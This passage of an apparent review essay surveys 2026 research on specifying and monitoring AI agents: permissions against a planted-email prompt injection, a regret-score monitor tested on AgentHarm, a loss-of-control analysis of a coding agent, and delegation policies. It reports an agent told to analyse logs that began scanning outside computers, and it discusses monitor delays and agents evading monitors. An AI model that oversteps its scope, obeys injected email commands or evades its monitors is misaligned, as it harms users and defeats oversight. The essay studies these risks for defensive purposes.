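Permissions written for each task did almost as well as the loose fixed ones and prevented the harmful action. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used only one planted email and an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system still allowed forwarding when the user asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, because that request lets anyone who can send the user an email set the agent's task.

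*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes four questions to ask before every action: who gave the command, whether the overall task is legitimate, whether the action serves that task, and whether the information stays where it belongs. The command in the planted email fails the first question.

Strict enforcement doesn't help if the rule is wrong. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the rule searches for the company's domain anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept a longer outside address that contains that domain. Users can review the permissions before the agent starts, but few office workers would spot this mistake.

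*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates requirements from instructions to household robots. Its system looks up the physical properties of the things mentioned in an instruction and uses a language model to combine them. For "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it finds that an emergency stop could spill the soup on the child, and requires gentler braking. But gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance, so the robot would also have to drive more slowly. The system expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazardous ones, and both human raters and another language model preferred its results to those of simpler prompts.

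### Regret thresholds: deciding in advance when to stop

Engineers who can't list every task may still be able to decide when an agent must stop and call a person. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for this that extends van Lamsweerde and Letier's analysis of goals and what might obstruct them.

1. Engineers list the agent's goals, the obstacles to each goal and the possible responses, from carrying on to calling the emergency services.
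2. In a workshop, they look for situations in which the agent does its job and still causes harm. For each, they record what the agent did and what would have been better. For example, an elderly-care agent speaks to a resident who is trying to stand up, when it should have called a caregiver.
3. They set thresholds for a "regret" score, which become safety requirements.
4. While the agent runs, a monitor calculates the score and looks for "surprise", an observation that the goal model did not anticipate.
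5. The score and the surprise signal determine which responses the agent may choose.

Repeated surprises send the engineers back to the goal model, much as a new design decision starts another round of York's spiral. The score is

regret = P · S / T, up to a maximum of 1

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% with each recent prompt from the agent. S is 0.5 times the user's response time relative to the expected time, plus 0.3 times the share of prompts the user refuses, plus 0.2 times the share the user abandons. T is the user's trust, which starts at 1 and falls faster when regret is high.

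In the paper's example, a resident takes 15 seconds to answer instead of 5, which helps bring S to 1.58. After five prompts, P is 0.212. With trust (T) at 0.6, the score is 0.56, and a sixth prompt would raise it to 0.65. The example does not explain why trust is so low. By the printed formula, five such prompts would reduce it only to about 0.94.

| Regret score | Surprise? | What the agent may do |
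|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | No | Carry on, or record the anomaly |
| Below 0.6 | Yes | Slow down, ask for more information or notify somebody |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes or no | Interrupt the task or switch to a fail-safe mode |
| 0.8 or more | Yes or no | Hand over to a person |

When the regret score is above 0.6, it overrides surprise, which is where the paper's title comes from. A frozen sensor produces no surprise signal, but the regret score comes from the interaction log and keeps rising.

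The score's weakness is that it does not measure the harm that the agent's next action could do. In a care home, unanswered reminders may well mean that somebody needs help. But when the email agent attaches the cost calculation, it has not yet prompted anybody, and the employee has answered as fast as usual. P is 0.1, S is 0.5 and T is 1, so the score is 0.05 and the agent carries on.

### What the tests of the regret score found

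Almohammadi and colleagues first ran a simulation with 100 random seeds of 100 steps each. In the scenario below, the sensor has frozen.

| Version | Runs with a silent failure | Average steps before intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 4.1 |
| Trust held constant | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise sensor only | 96% | 72.0 |

The setup makes this result unsurprising. A method that relies only on a sensor will do badly when the sensor freezes. The simulated user also resisted the agent at about 70% of steps, and such resistance raises the regret score. The regret-based method raised no false alarms, but the researchers counted an alarm as false only if the score was below its own threshold, regardless of whether there was any danger. The simulation is more useful for choosing thresholds. Raising the lower threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 violated two of the five formal safety properties in 99%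 of runs, so the researchers recommend at most 0.7.

The second test used AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests for agents with tools. The researchers recorded how seven models responded, then calculated which further requests the regret score would have blocked.

| Model | Refused before | Refused or blocked after | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100% | Tool calls |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% | Tool calls |
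| Gemma-4-31B | 6.8% | 7.4% | Keywords |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.6% | Keywords |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0% | Keywords |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 0% | 0% | Keywords |
| Hermes-405B | 0% | 0% | Keywords |

Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens models that already refuse most harmful requests but can't replace safety training. They may be right, though they also scored the two groups of models differently. Keyword scoring counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", so a model that replied that it lacked the tools for the task was counted as complying. The researchers acknowledge that this understates refusals.

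Other figures raise doubts. The paper describes 44 harmful behaviours in four variants each, which makes 176 scenarios, but it reports 208. The percentages for the six models other than Claude fit a total of 176, not 208. The refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B fell, although a filter that only blocks requests cannot reduce refusals.

In the test, the score also used information that it would lack in real use. The researchers replaced the user's response time with a number for the type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. By the printed formula, if no prompts are refused or abandoned, the score then crosses the 0.6 threshold at the second tool call in a cybercrime scenario and at about the seventh in a copyright scenario, but sending a harmful email takes only one call. The paper gives no results for harmless requests, so the filter's effect on legitimate work is unknown.

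The researchers present their results as evidence that the method is feasible, and they plan to test it on real deployment logs. For now, the formula is probably less useful than the workshop question about how an agent could do its job and still cause harm.

### A coding agent and the people around it

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a coding agent that works on the software of the AI company that built it. They focus on the loss of people's ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They use public documents to describe a typical company and apply three methods.

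| Method | What analysts look for | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA, a relative of STPA for early concepts | Missing responsibilities in published plans | The plans name somebody who may extend a model's use, but nobody who may restrict it |
| STPA | Unsafe commands and their causes | The safety team shuts the agent down too late because a warning was waiting in a queue |
| FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method | Ordinary variations that add up to danger | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation first, then checks the code against it instead of judging the code independently |

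STECA alone produced about 50 findings. One concerns a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, and the company might already have merged the agent's code into the main system. This suggests the following requirement: "The company shall not merge an agent's change until the monitor has reported on it." Carlucci and colleagues do not state it in these words.

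STECA and STPA worked unchanged, but FRAM needed a little adaptation because it normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, and language models don't. The analysis did not need a list of coding tasks, because the danger comes from the agent's permission to change the company's software, whatever the user has asked for.

Carlucci and colleagues did not check these candidate hazards against a real company's operations, and they expect other analysts to draw different diagrams. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job properly, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

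### How much can engineers settle in advance?

Carlucci and colleagues' experience supports the view that requirements engineering carries over to agents with some adaptation. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, agree and propose a written delegation policy that lists what an agent may do alone, what it may only propose and what it must never do. Their hospital agent may read a patient's chart alone and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign a discharge order. It must also stop if data is still missing from the chart after two hours.

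Before writing this policy, the team has to justify using an agent at all. For the hospital, Arora and colleagues suggest that the agent should cut discharge delays or medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. They reject an agent for a code-review task because a simpler program would be enough. They consulted two experienced practitioners but have not tried the policy on a working system.

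The opposing view is that when tasks are open-ended, a list of requirements written at design time is too incomplete to be the main safeguard. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners and found that teams typically discover requirements by repeated revision. They decide roughly what they need, build the agent, watch it and revise. One team told an agent to act as an "analyst" of computer logs, and it began writing scripts to scan outside computers. The practitioner who described this proposed rewriting the agent's instructions. In a small project with a clear scope, however, the first written requirements were largely right.

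The interviews show how teams work but don't establish whether their agents are safe. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), discussing a chatbot for a personnel department, notes that comparative evidence has not yet settled how complete such elicitation is. Learning from failures also requires a place where failures do no damage. Somebody has to set its limits before the first run, which is itself design-time elicitation.

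The two views differ less on requirements that hold for every task. Engineers can write down and enforce a requirement such as "Never sign a discharge order" before anybody uses the agent. But whether the email agent may send the cost calculation depends on the request, so a fixed rule will either keep the calculation from the auditors or let customers see it.

The company could avoid that choice by replacing its general email agent with one for quotes and one for audits, each with fixed permissions. It would then have to turn down requests that fit neither, and employees who find that inconvenient may ask for the general agent back.
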